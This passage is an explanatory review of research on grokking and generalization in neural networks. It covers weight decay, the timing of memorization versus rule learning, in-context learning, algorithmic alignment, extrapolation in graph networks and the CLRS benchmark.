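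A long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on unseen inputs is not enough to show that a network has switched from stored answers to a rule. Such a delay can also occur in ridge regression, where weight decay shrinks what remains of the random initial weights and no rule replaces a lookup table. For modular addition, the evidence for a switch comes from examining the network's internals.

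### How leftover error can build new features

Ridge regression uses fixed features, but a neural network that groks modular addition develops new ones. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) propose that weight decay causes the network to develop these features by preventing a perfect fit. Their theory applies to squared loss, which measures how far each output is from its target value. With weight decay, a network can choose the right answer for every training example while its outputs still fall slightly short of their targets.

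The shortfall is largest for patterns that the network represents weakly. Let Λ be the strength of a pattern, meaning how readily small parameter changes can move the outputs along it. In a network with one hidden layer, the missing fraction of the pattern is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ).

With λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 is about 2% short of its target, while one of strength 0.02 is 50% short. In modular addition, the patterns that matter are the waves of the periodic algorithm. The leftover error continues to strengthen them after the network has fitted the training data, while weight decay weakens them. Pracher and colleagues describe the balance with this equation:

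rate of change of Λ = 2λ · (*ay* / (Λ + 2λ) − Λ).

Here *y* is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and *a* measures how strongly the leftover error reinforces it. Because of the factor 2λ in front, the strength changes slowly when decay is weak. But a larger λ also lowers the strength at which growth stops. If *ay* is 1, for example, the final strength is 0.99 for λ = 0.01 and 0.41 for λ = 1. A network that needs a strength of 0.5 to answer unseen sums will therefore eventually succeed with λ = 0.01 but never with λ = 1.

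This gives weight decay a different role from the one in the efficiency argument, where it selects between circuits that can already answer the training examples. The two accounts are compatible, since weight decay could help build a rule and later favor it. Cross-entropy, the loss in most of the earlier experiments, never reaches exactly zero, so some error remains even without weight decay. That might help explain grokking without weight decay, but the theory does not cover this case.

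As predicted, the time until networks began to generalize was inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues point out that this result is not specific to their theory, because ridge regression with fixed features has the same timing. A network trained on addition modulo 97 provides more specific evidence. Its periodic patterns kept sharpening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had stopped rising for much of that time. The equation is strongly simplified, since it follows one pattern at a time and assumes that *a* is positive and roughly constant.

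### Too little and too much weight decay

Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. After 24,000 updates, most networks with weak decay had only memorized the training data. Those with intermediate decay grokked, and those with very strong decay could not even fit the training data. A smaller set of transformers showed a similar pattern.

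Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, measured these boundaries in four-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | Memorization, with almost no grokking |
| 0.1 | Nearly all networks grok, after about 1,090 epochs |
| 2 | Networks grok after about 83 epochs |
| 10 | Collapse, with identical patterns in all attention heads |

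Verma's lower boundary for weight decay, estimated from 210 runs, applies to a fixed length of training, whereas Varma and colleagues studied which solution a network ends up with after very long training. The boundary therefore doesn't contradict their finding that the critical dataset size is independent of decay strength. It also depends on the architecture, and was about 0.051 for a network without attention and 0.014 for Mamba. Verma doesn't claim that weight decay is necessary, and cites work by Yıldırım in which a change to the attention mechanism led to generalization without it.

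The simple efficiency argument compares two circuits that both fit the training data, so it doesn't account for the upper limit on weight decay. If the penalty is strong enough, either circuit may add more to the penalty than it removes from the training loss, and the network then loses both the stored answers and the rule.

Even within the favorable range, networks did not always keep the rule. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs with decay strengths from 0.1 to 2, and four reached high held-out accuracy and then lost it. Varma and colleagues had predicted a reversal when the training set shrinks, but the training set in these runs did not shrink.

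## Which solution training finds first: model size, amount of data and variety

Circuit efficiency describes which solution weight decay favors in the long run, but training still has to reach that solution. A network first reaches the solution it can learn faster, and how fast it learns each one depends on the network's size and the training data. A network that learns the rule before it has stored the answers shows no delay in generalizing. If the network takes much longer to learn the rule than to store the answers, training may end before it learns the rule.

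### Timing the two solutions

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a revised version of their capacity study, timed both kinds of learning in two-layer transformers of many sizes:

- **Memorization time** is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels. The random data contain as many examples as the training set for division.
- **Generalization time** is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out pairs in division modulo a prime, after training on half of all pairs.

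For a given prime, the smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the rule within the time allowed. Somewhat larger networks did well on training and held-out pairs at the same time. Still larger ones fitted the training pairs first and generalized later.

Delays depend on more than whether a network has room for the table. The revised paper estimates capacity at about 0.79 bits per parameter, down from 2.16, so the table for the prime 113 needs about 55,000 parameters. Based on the trend across primes, however, consistent delays for 113 start at about 140,000 parameters. Networks between these sizes could have stored the answers, but they generalized at once.

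The reason is that a network memorizes slowly when the data would fill much of its capacity. If *f* is the share of capacity that the data need, memorization takes roughly 12.07 · e^(11.1*f*) epochs. In this table, the network doubles in size from each row to the next:

| Share of capacity needed | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 1,030 |
| 20% | about 110 |
| 10% | about 37 |
| 5% | about 21 |

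Each doubling makes generalization only about 2.2 times faster. The first doubling in the table makes memorization nine times faster, so memorization soon becomes the faster of the two.

For ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye compared the model size at which the two times cross with the size at which every run began to show a delay. The two sizes rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but delays began at about a third fewer parameters than the crossing point. This result is weaker than a forecast because the generalization times and the delays come from the same training runs. The gap between the two sizes also changed with the training settings. For networks of different depths, only 2 of 25 cases gave a usable comparison.

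### A prediction for larger primes

A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorize. When Song and Ye extended their fitted curves to larger primes, the range of network sizes in which memorization comes first narrowed and then vanished at a prime of about 168, with a wide uncertainty range of 149 to 193. Above that point, no network of any size should consistently memorize before it generalizes.

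They then trained networks on larger primes, and counted a size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs at that size had a delay. Three sizes met this condition at 173, one at 181, one at 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. Delays returned at 197 when the networks trained on 40% of the pairs or fewer, which fits the theory because a smaller training set is quicker to memorize.

The trend is therefore right, but 168 is not a sharp limit. At 197, some runs still had delays of one to six epochs, and the two directly measured times crossed at about 12 million parameters, although the fitted curves had predicted no crossing.

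### More data or a wider network

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, looked at larger changes in the amount of data. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, with two hidden layers. Kataria tried 384 configurations of task, width, data, learning rate and weight decay, and 297 of them generalized within 150,000 steps. For these, the time to generalize roughly followed

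*T* ∝ *H*^(−0.27) · *D*^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64).

Here *T* is the number of steps from the start of training to 95% held-out accuracy, *H* is the width, *D* is the share of all possible pairs in the training set, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. *T* therefore includes the time the network takes to memorize. Doubling the training data cuts *T* by about 75%, and doubling the width cuts it by 17%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of *T*.

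Width had a larger effect in Song and Ye's transformers, where doubling it cut generalization time to less than a quarter. Many of their networks were narrower than Kataria's narrowest, which may explain part of the difference. Width might matter much more in small networks than in larger ones, but the two studies also used different architectures.

The formula for data also has limits. Kataria's smallest training sets contained 30% of all pairs, well above the critical dataset size for modular addition. If the formula held at 10%, networks would take about nine times as long to generalize as at 30%. But according to Varma and colleagues, the time rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, and below the critical size a network may never generalize.

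### Does weak weight decay prevent generalization or delay it?

Nearly all of Kataria's networks generalized when weight decay was 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical strength of about 1, networks keep the memorizing solution no matter how long they train. This conjecture would conflict with Varma and colleagues' finding that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

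Like Verma's lower boundary, however, Kataria's applies to a fixed length of training. The runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and many networks below the boundary did generalize. By Kataria's formula, reducing weight decay from 1 to 0.1 makes generalization take about 4.4 times as long, so slow runs would not generalize before the limit. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained three transformers for longer with a weight decay of 0.1. All three generalized, on average about 200,000 steps after they had fitted the training data.

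Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how the parameter norm affects when a network generalizes. They first recorded the norm at which an MLP normally generalizes. In new runs, they rescaled the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The networks generalized at every norm tested, but much later at high norms. Raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time to generalize. A study with a fixed number of steps would record the slowest runs as failures to generalize. The effect changed in networks with normalization layers, where the size of the parameters no longer sets the size of the outputs.

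Pracher and colleagues also attribute the memorization they saw with weak weight decay to stopping training too soon. Song and Ye found consistent grokking for some primes without weight decay, but they used dropout throughout, which may have had a similar effect. Kataria's boundary therefore probably separates settings where networks reliably generalize within 150,000 steps from settings where they may need longer.

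In the simpler statistical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), excessive weight decay can keep a model from reaching a given accuracy no matter how long it trains.

### Separating architecture from optimizer settings

Comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret when the training settings also differ. Manir and Rupa first found that transformers took 2.18 times as long as MLPs to generalize after fitting the training data. With better-chosen settings for each, the averages were 50,800 steps for transformers and 45,600 for MLPs, a ratio of 1.11.

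The second comparison used the weight decay that had worked best for each architecture in a first trial, and the ratio rose to 1.90. The paper treats 1.90 as the true effect of architecture, but the evidence is weak. The transformers' average was still 50,800 steps, so the whole increase came from faster MLPs. The five transformer runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 38,700 steps.

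The two architectures also used different optimizers, the algorithms that update the parameters, so neither ratio measures the effect of architecture alone. The best weight decay in the first trial was 0.001 for the MLPs and 5 for the transformers. A boundary such as Kataria's can therefore be interpreted only together with the optimizer used to find it.

The effect of depth is similarly unclear. In one experiment, all five four-layer MLPs failed, while most of the two-layer and eight-layer ones generalized. But the eight-layer networks were also wider and had extra connections that stabilize training. In another experiment, Manir and Rupa trained four-layer MLPs with two groups of settings and three versions of the nonlinear step (GELU, ReLU and tanh):

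| Nonlinear step | Width 256, weight decay 0.002, lower learning rate | Width 512, weight decay 0.0005, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 generalized | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A depth of four layers is clearly not an obstacle in itself. GELU networks did worst with the first group of settings, where they could not even fit the training data. Manir and Rupa attribute this to excessive weight decay. With the second group, GELU networks did best and generalized more than four times as fast as ReLU networks.

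### Variety and learning from context

Adding examples of one task is different from adding new tasks. Researchers study the effect of variety through in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from its input without changing its parameters. A model trained on a fixed set of tasks can learn this general skill, or it can memorize the tasks and recognize which one it has been given.

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) report that several groups found in 2022 and 2023 that networks switch sharply from memorizing to in-context learning as the number of tasks grows. One explanation was that networks lack the capacity to memorize more tasks. Nguyen and Reddy tested this with a small transformer. They gave it a sequence of 100 labeled items, followed by one of the same items without its label. Each item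 had a randomly assigned label that never changed, so the network could either memorize the label or copy it from the sequence.

The network stored the labels when the training set had far fewer than 10,000 items, and learned to copy when the set had far more. Near 10,000, runs with different random starting points ended with one solution or the other, and rarely with a mixture.

Their theory attributes the switch to the relative speeds of memorization and copying. Early in training, the copying circuit develops at a rate proportional to *c*/*N*, where *N* is the number of labeled items in the sequence and *c* is the average probability that the memorizing part of the network still gives to the wrong label. *c* starts near one half and falls toward zero as the network stores the labels. If *c* reaches zero before the copying circuit has formed, no error remains to drive the circuit's development.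 More items slow storage, which gives copying more time to develop. Weight decay was almost zero in these experiments, which removed the pressure that usually leads to grokking in modular arithmetic.

### Four strategies for predicting a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that both speed and capacity matter, but at different levels of variety. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Weather would be an example if the chance of rain tomorrow depended only on whether it rains today. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The network saw a sequence from one chain and had to predict the next state.

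It could do this in four ways:

| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predicts each state according to its frequency in the sequence | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts what came next |
| Memorizing | Recognizes a training chain by its frequencies and applies its stored probabilities | Recognizes a training chain by its transitions and applies its stored probabilities |

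The memorizing strategies store the training chains rather than whole sequences, so they also work on new sequences from those chains and fail only on new chains. A test on held-out sequences from the training chains would therefore not reveal this failure.

The researchers identified a separate circuit for each strategy. In the better memorizing circuit, the second attention layer combines information from the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain's probabilities.

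All the networks began with the simple generalizing strategy. What happened next depended on the number of chains in training:

| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network turns to memorizing, first with frequencies and later with transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the better generalizing strategy, then gradually replaces it with memorizing |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns the better generalizing strategy and keeps it |

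In the middle range, greater variety delays memorization but does not prevent it, so a network that predicts new chains well at one point in training can lose this ability later.

The first threshold depends on which strategy forms faster. The better generalizing strategy takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer as the number grows. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the two speeds. When they slowed the formation of the generalizing circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, especially the first, because that test left the architecture and the available solutions unchanged.

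The second threshold appears to depend on capacity. Above it, the network can no longer store the chains well enough to beat the general strategy. The evidence is less direct, because networks close to the threshold take an extremely long time to memorize the chains. The figure of 7,000 is an estimate based on how quickly this time grew, and a separate estimate gave about 5,000. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the component that turns the chain's identity into a prediction lowered the threshold tenfold. A more powerful network may therefore need more variety to keep a general strategy permanently.

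### Why memorization can come second

In the middle range, the network generalizes first and memorizes later, which is the reverse of grokking. The order differs because memorizing gives a lower training loss than the general strategy in the Markov task. A network that recognizes the chain can use its exact probabilities, while the general strategy has to estimate them from a short sequence. Memorizing has no such advantage in modular arithmetic, where the rule already gives the right answer for every training example.

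Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three other kinds of task, including linear regression. They explain it as a trade-off between training loss and complexity. Memorizing many tasks requires a complex solution, which is a disadvantage early in training, but its lower loss matters more as training continues. Their model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training without using the transformers' parameters. It also predicted that the time before memorization takes over would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

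### The number of tasks and their spread

Adding tasks often adds data as well, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divided a fixed total of 1.2 million training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks. The performance gap between training tasks and new tasks narrowed as the number of tasks grew, even though each task had fewer prompts. The gap narrowed partly because results on the training tasks got worse in a kernel method, but mainly because results on new tasks improved in a model that learned its own features.

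Training on many tasks may not produce a general rule if the tasks are too similar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions, representing each function's weights as a direction on a sphere. They limited the training tasks to directions within a certain angle of a central one. When the angle was small, the networks learned a specialized solution that failed outside the training region. When it reached about 120 degrees, they learned a solution that worked over the whole sphere, including directions outside the training region. The angle needed was about the same regardless of how many weights the functions had.

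## How well the architecture fits the algorithm

A network's structure, like varied training data, can push it toward a solution that works outside the training region. Many tasks have a known algorithm, and if a network's parts match the algorithm's steps, training only has to find those steps, not the whole procedure.

### Matching modules to steps

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, made this idea precise with a measure called sample complexity, the number of training examples it takes to learn a function. Let *g* be the correct function and *f* the function that training produces from examples drawn from a distribution *D*. Training succeeds if

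P[‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, with *x* drawn from *D*.

Here ε is the largest error that still counts as correct, and δ is the allowed probability of a larger error. The sample complexity C(*g*, ε, δ) is the smallest number of examples for which training succeeds.

Now suppose that a network consists of *n* modules, each a small network of its own. It algorithmically aligns with *g* if there are functions *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the steps of an algorithm, that meet two conditions:

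- Replacing each module with its step makes the whole network compute *g*.
- Every step is easy to learn, so that *n* · maxᵢ C(*f*ᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ *M*.

A smaller *M* means better alignment. Xu and colleagues prove that such a network can learn *g* from *M* examples, with ε and δ larger only by constant factors. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the modules before it, along with auxiliary labels that give the correct result of its own step.
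- Small changes in the training inputs change the learned function only slightly.
- The learned functions magnify small differences between inputs by no more than a fixed factor.

The first assumption is the least realistic, because ordinary training adjusts all the modules at once and usually provides only the final answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to cover ordinary training.

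*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* also compares two architectures on a simple function. Each of ℓ objects has a number *X*ᵢ, and the task is to add up (*X*ᵢ − *X*ⱼ)² over all ordered pairs. A graph neural network applies one module to every pair and adds the results, so the module only has to learn (*x* − *y*)². A plain MLP receives all the numbers at once and has to learn a separate term for each pair. Each term contributes 4 to the formula for an upper bound on the number of examples needed. With 25 objects there are 600 ordered pairs, so the total is 2,400 for the MLP and 4 for the graph network's module. In general, the MLP's bound is larger by a factor of order ℓ². Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that an MLP needs that many more examples.

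### Finding the shortest path

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. If every edge has a length, the Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node. It starts with 0 at the source and a very large number everywhere else, then repeats one update:

*d*ₖ(*u*) = min over *v* of [*d*ₖ₋₁(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*)].

*w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the edge between *v* and *u*. The minimum covers the neighbors of *u* and *u* itself, with *w*(*u*, *u*) = 0. After *k* rounds, *d*ₖ(*u*) is the length of the shortest path to *u* that uses at most *k* edges.

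For example, take a source S and edges S–A of length 4, S–B of length 1, B–A of length 2 and A–C of length 3:

| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | very large | very large | very large |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | very large |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

In round 2, the route to A through B has length 1 + 2 = 3 and replaces the direct route. C still uses A's old value in that round, so C's distance is correct only after round 3.

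A graph neural network has nearly the same form. It keeps a list of numbers *h* for each node and updates all nodes in rounds. If it combines information from the neighbors by taking a minimum, the update is

*h*ₖ(*u*) = min over *v* of MLP(*h*ₖ₋₁(*u*), *h*ₖ₋₁(*v*), *w*(*v*, *u*)).

The architecture already contains the loops over rounds, nodes and neighbors, and it takes the minimum. The module only has to learn to add a distance and an edge length. A plain MLP would have to learn the loops too.

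Many graph networks add up the module's outputs instead of taking the minimum. For two routes of length 4 and 3, the sum is 7, but the shortest length is 3. These networks can approximate the minimum by computing −ln(*e*^(−4) + *e*^(−3)), which is about 2.69, and scaling up the distances first makes the approximation closer. But the modules then have to approximate exponentials and logarithms, which is much harder than addition.

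Graph networks that use sums can still learn to find shortest paths, at least on familiar inputs. Xu and colleagues used sums in their experiments, including a game whose solution is a shortest path with costs that the network has to learn. Networks with four rounds reached 94% accuracy on held-out games and those with seven reached 95%, while networks with fewer than four did not generalize well. Bellman-Ford would need seven rounds. The researchers explain the success with four by a version of the algorithm that searches from both ends and meets in the middle. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easy it can be to find a matching algorithm once the result is known.

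In a simpler task, networks saw 25 treasures and had to give the difference between the highest and lowest value. An MLP fitted the training data perfectly but scored only 9% on held-out examples. Deep Sets, an architecture that applies one module to each object and adds the results, scored 96%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value, so that only a subtraction remained, the MLP scored 100%. Another task was to name the colors of the two treasures farthest apart, which requires comparing pairs. Deep Sets scored only 21% on it, while graph networks scored above 90%.

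### A lookup table can align too

All these tests drew training and held-out inputs from the same distribution, as the definition requires. *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (2020) argues that alignment therefore need not predict accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose a network has to judge which of two pictured objects is larger. It could reduce each picture to a size and compare the sizes, or it could turn each picture into a short code, called a hash, and look up the answer for that pair of codes in a memory. According to the paper, an MLP can easily learn either method, but the memory has no entries for objects unlike those in training.

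A memory of individual pictures would fail on held-out pictures too, so its sample complexity would be high. The objection is stronger if each code covers many pictures. In the paper's data, brightness has ten levels. If training used only the lowest six, a table with 36 entries would cover every pair of those levels. It would correctly answer every held-out question from the training distribution but have no entries for brighter objects.

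The researchers trained networks on roughly the lower two thirds of a property's range and tested them on the rest. They compared an MLP with a network that reduces each picture to a single number before comparing:

| Property | MLP, unfamiliar range | Single-number comparison, unfamiliar range |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Horizontal position | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| Brightness | 78.5% | 97.7% |

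The experiments on size also varied the number of training examples. The number a network needed to do well on familiar sizes did not predict its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This supports the claim that the original measure is a poor predictor. But the MLP did far better on unfamiliar objects than a pure lookup table could, so the result doesn't show that networks learn hashes.

Reducing a picture to one number probably helps because it leaves less room for unfamiliar pictures to land outside the range covered by training. When the researchers allowed two numbers per picture, the training pictures lay close to a line, but the test pictures strayed from it into areas where the comparison function had not been trained.

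The paper's amended definition still requires accuracy on the full distribution *D* but draws the training examples from a truncated version, *D*ₛ = T(*D*, β, **u**), where **u** lists the properties whose range is cut and β sets the size of the cut. The 36-entry table fails this requirement no matter how many examples it gets. In the experiments, the network that extrapolated better also scored better on the new measure. But computing the measure requires data from outside the training range, so it measures extrapolation directly and can't predict it from the architecture.

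### Straight lines outside the training range

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), by the six researchers who introduced the original definition, instead examines what a single module computes far from its training data.

The modules are usually ReLU networks, whose outputs consist of straight pieces joined at bends. For example, the function

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) + 2 · max(0, *x* − 1) + 2 · max(0, *x* − 2)

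equals *x*² at 0, 1, 2 and 3. It has no bends above 2, so from there it rises by 5 for every step of 1. At *x* = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100.

Along any straight line, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, though possibly only far beyond any input of interest. The paper proves a stronger result for extremely wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, whose internal features barely change during training. In any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In the paper's experiments, ordinary networks also became close to linear outside the training range.

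Such a network therefore can't extrapolate most curves, but it can extrapolate a linear function. A second theorem shows that it converges to the correct linear function as the number of training examples grows, provided that the examples cover every direction.

This explains why the choice between a minimum and a sum matters so much on unfamiliar graphs. With the minimum built in, the module for shortest paths learns a linear function, which stays correct for longer distances. With a sum, it learns a curve that is accurate only within the training range and continues as a straight line beyond it. In the paper's experiments, networks with the minimum built in extrapolated well to unfamiliar graphs, while those with sums did not. *Extrapolatable Relational Reasoning with Comparators in Low-Dimensional Manifolds* has a similar result for finding the largest number in a set, with training numbers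 below 100 and test numbers from 100 to 200. Deep Sets had a mean squared error of 73.2 when it averaged over the objects and 0.51 when it took their maximum.

The stricter condition in Xu's slides on *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* is linear algorithmic alignment, which requires that the network can reproduce the algorithm with modules that learn only linear functions, so a lookup table can't be a module. The general link between this condition and extrapolation is a hypothesis, which theorems and experiments support for particular tasks. The nonlinear part of the algorithm can also be built into the input. For instance, if a network receives the logarithms of two numbers, it only has to add them to get the logarithm of the product.

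The training data still matter when the architecture fits the algorithm. A graph network with a built-in maximum provably learns the correct function for finding the highest number of edges at any node, if the training graphs vary enough. The proof requires four quantities to vary independently across those graphs: the highest and lowest numbers of edges at a node, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. A training set made up only of rings fails this condition, since every node in a ring has two edges.

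### A guarantee for graphs of any size

A linear module can still learn the wrong coefficients. The one for shortest paths could learn to compute 1.01 times the distance plus the edge length, and the error would grow with each round. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, give conditions that rule this out. They train a graph network with a built-in minimum on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs, mostly short paths, and add a penalty on each nonzero parameter.

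The proof works by counting parameters. Suppose the network has *L* rounds, its modules have *m* layers, and it must carry out *K* steps of Bellman-Ford.

- The algorithm can run on *mL* + *mK* + *K* nonzero parameters, which is three in the simplest case.
- The training set includes graphs that no network with fewer nonzero parameters can answer accurately, so the lowest possible loss is known.
- A network with so few parameters can only multiply distances and edge lengths by constants before adding them and taking the minimum.
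- The remaining training paths have different lengths, and together they force these constants to the right values.

If the loss is within a small ε of its minimum, the network's answer for any node in any graph is between 1 − *M*ε and 1 + *M*ε times the correct distance. Here *M* is the number of nodes that the source can reach in the training graphs.

Although training accuracy alone cannot separate a rule from a lookup table, the loss can do so here, because the architecture and the penalty exclude the alternatives. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach a loss this low. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count of nonzero parameters with the sum of their absolute values, which gradient descent can reduce. They trained networks on two steps of Bellman-Ford, then ran them once or three times in a row on random graphs with about five edges per node. These are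 the average relative errors:

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Both networks had the minimum operation built in, so the architecture alone does not explain why one learned a more accurate rule. The number of nodes had little effect on accuracy in a single run. Accuracy fell when the networks were applied repeatedly, even though the longest computation covered only six edges.

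### Learning whole algorithms

In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers try to train networks to carry out known algorithms step by step. The field's best-known benchmark, CLRS, contains 30 algorithms from a standard textbook (*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, 2026). It tests networks on much larger problems than those in training. A common setup trains on problems with 16 items and tests on problems with 64. Most training data contain hints, which give the correct intermediate state after each step.

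Results differ widely between algorithms. According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), existing methods consistently solve breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from one node, but have very mixed results on depth-first search. On Bellman-Ford, they get most nodes right but seldom a whole graph. A network that gets each node right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 nodes of a graph right only 14% of the time. DNAR, a design by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova that closely mirrors the algorithms' operations, reached 100% on several problems.

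Hints don't guarantee that a network follows the intended steps. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort, which moves one number at a time into its place. Over 1,000 training steps, the error on final answers fell quickly while the error on the hints barely changed. They also decoded the network's intermediate states as if they were final answers. For 32 of 64 sequences of length 16, the result was in order by step 4, whereas insertion sort never finished before step 14, so the network had found some other way to sort. Every item in this architecture can exchange information with every other item at each step, so nothing forces the network to move numbers one place at a time.

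Their own design enforces the intended procedure much more strictly. Items can exchange values only with their neighbors, each item has one of six roles, and the network receives the result of every comparison instead of learning to compare. After training on sequences of length 16, the network correctly sorted every test sequence of length 64 and 128.

An extra node collects information from the whole sequence and has to signal when the current number has reached its place. The network also needed labels for this signal. Without them, it sorted 0% of sequences correctly, even at length 16, although it had all the necessary information and labels for every role and value. The alignment theorem assumes auxiliary labels of this kind. But more supervision isn't always better. *FloydNet* (2026) tested a different architecture on CLRS problems with up to 256 items and found that networks trained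 without hints generally extrapolated better than those trained with them.

### When every training step is right and the rule still fails

Breadth-first search is one of the easiest algorithms for a graph network. At each step, a node counts as reached if it or any of its neighbors had already been reached. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) built a network that can express this update in a single step and trained it 23 times from different random starting points. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the search finished within five steps in 99% of them.

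The hardest test graphs were chains of 64 tightly connected clusters, with 1,024 nodes in total. Of the 23 networks, 17 were perfect on these chains. The other six had reproduced every hint for all 6,000 training graphs, but on the chains they marked nodes as reached too early after a number of correct steps. One made its first such error at step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. The researchers call this a premature flood.

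In these networks, the failure was triggered by the number of edges at each node divided by eight, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. Nodes in the clusters have about 15 edges, more than nearly all nodes in training. The unusual value gradually changes the internal state that the network carries from step to step, until its output flips. In one of the six networks, setting this input by hand to 1.6 caused a flood after 48 steps, 1.9 after 16 and 3.0 after two. All 23 networks were perfect on mazes that took about 400 steps to search but had few edges per node, so depth alone did not cause the failure.

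Three changes each removed every failure: holding the number-of-edges input at a typical value, training without that input, and adding 200 dense graphs to the training set. But a version without the input failed in 15 of 23 runs when it summed the neighbors' states instead of averaging them, since a sum also grows with the number of neighbors. One of the benchmark's own models, which doesn't receive the number of edges either, started flooding at step 18 on graphs with 1,600 nodes.

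Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend checking whether every input, and every sum or average inside the network, stays within its training range on the new graphs. This check would catch floods caused by unusually high values. Some of the benchmark's models instead flood at a fixed step on both sparse and dense graphs, and only a test on deep graphs reveals these floods.

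## When a rule carries over to longer inputs

Six of the networks in the last section reproduced every training step of breadth-first search but still failed on longer searches in dense graphs. Longer inputs are a clean test of whether a network computes its answers, because stored answers cannot help with them. A table could hold all 25 pairs for addition modulo 5, but it could not hold every input to a task on sequences of unlimited length. For example, a table of all 2,046 strings of zeros and ones with one to ten symbols has no entry for a string of 11. A network that still answers reliably at length 10,000 must be computing its answers in some way.

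Poor results on longer inputs are harder to interpret than good ones. They don't prove that a network stored its training answers, because a network that can add may still fail when the numbers appear in unfamiliar positions, as Yudin's shifted sums showed.

### How a table of short strings turns into a rule

In running parity, a network reads zeros and ones in order and reports whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A machine with two states can do this:

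| Current state | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

This is a lookup table with four entries, but the machine reuses it at every step, so it works for strings of any length.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols. A recurrent network applies the same function *f* at every step:

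*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the current symbol and *h*ₜ is the hidden vector, the network's only record of the input so far. The trained network was also correct on much longer strings, up to 10,000 symbols.

To see how this happened, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct hidden vector as one state of a machine. If two strings lead to the same vector, the network will respond identically to anything that follows, so they share a state. Early in training, the number of states grew until each string had its own, forming a complete branching tree that is close to a table of stored answers. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once every step led to an existing state, the machine was finite, and the error fell at all lengths at once.

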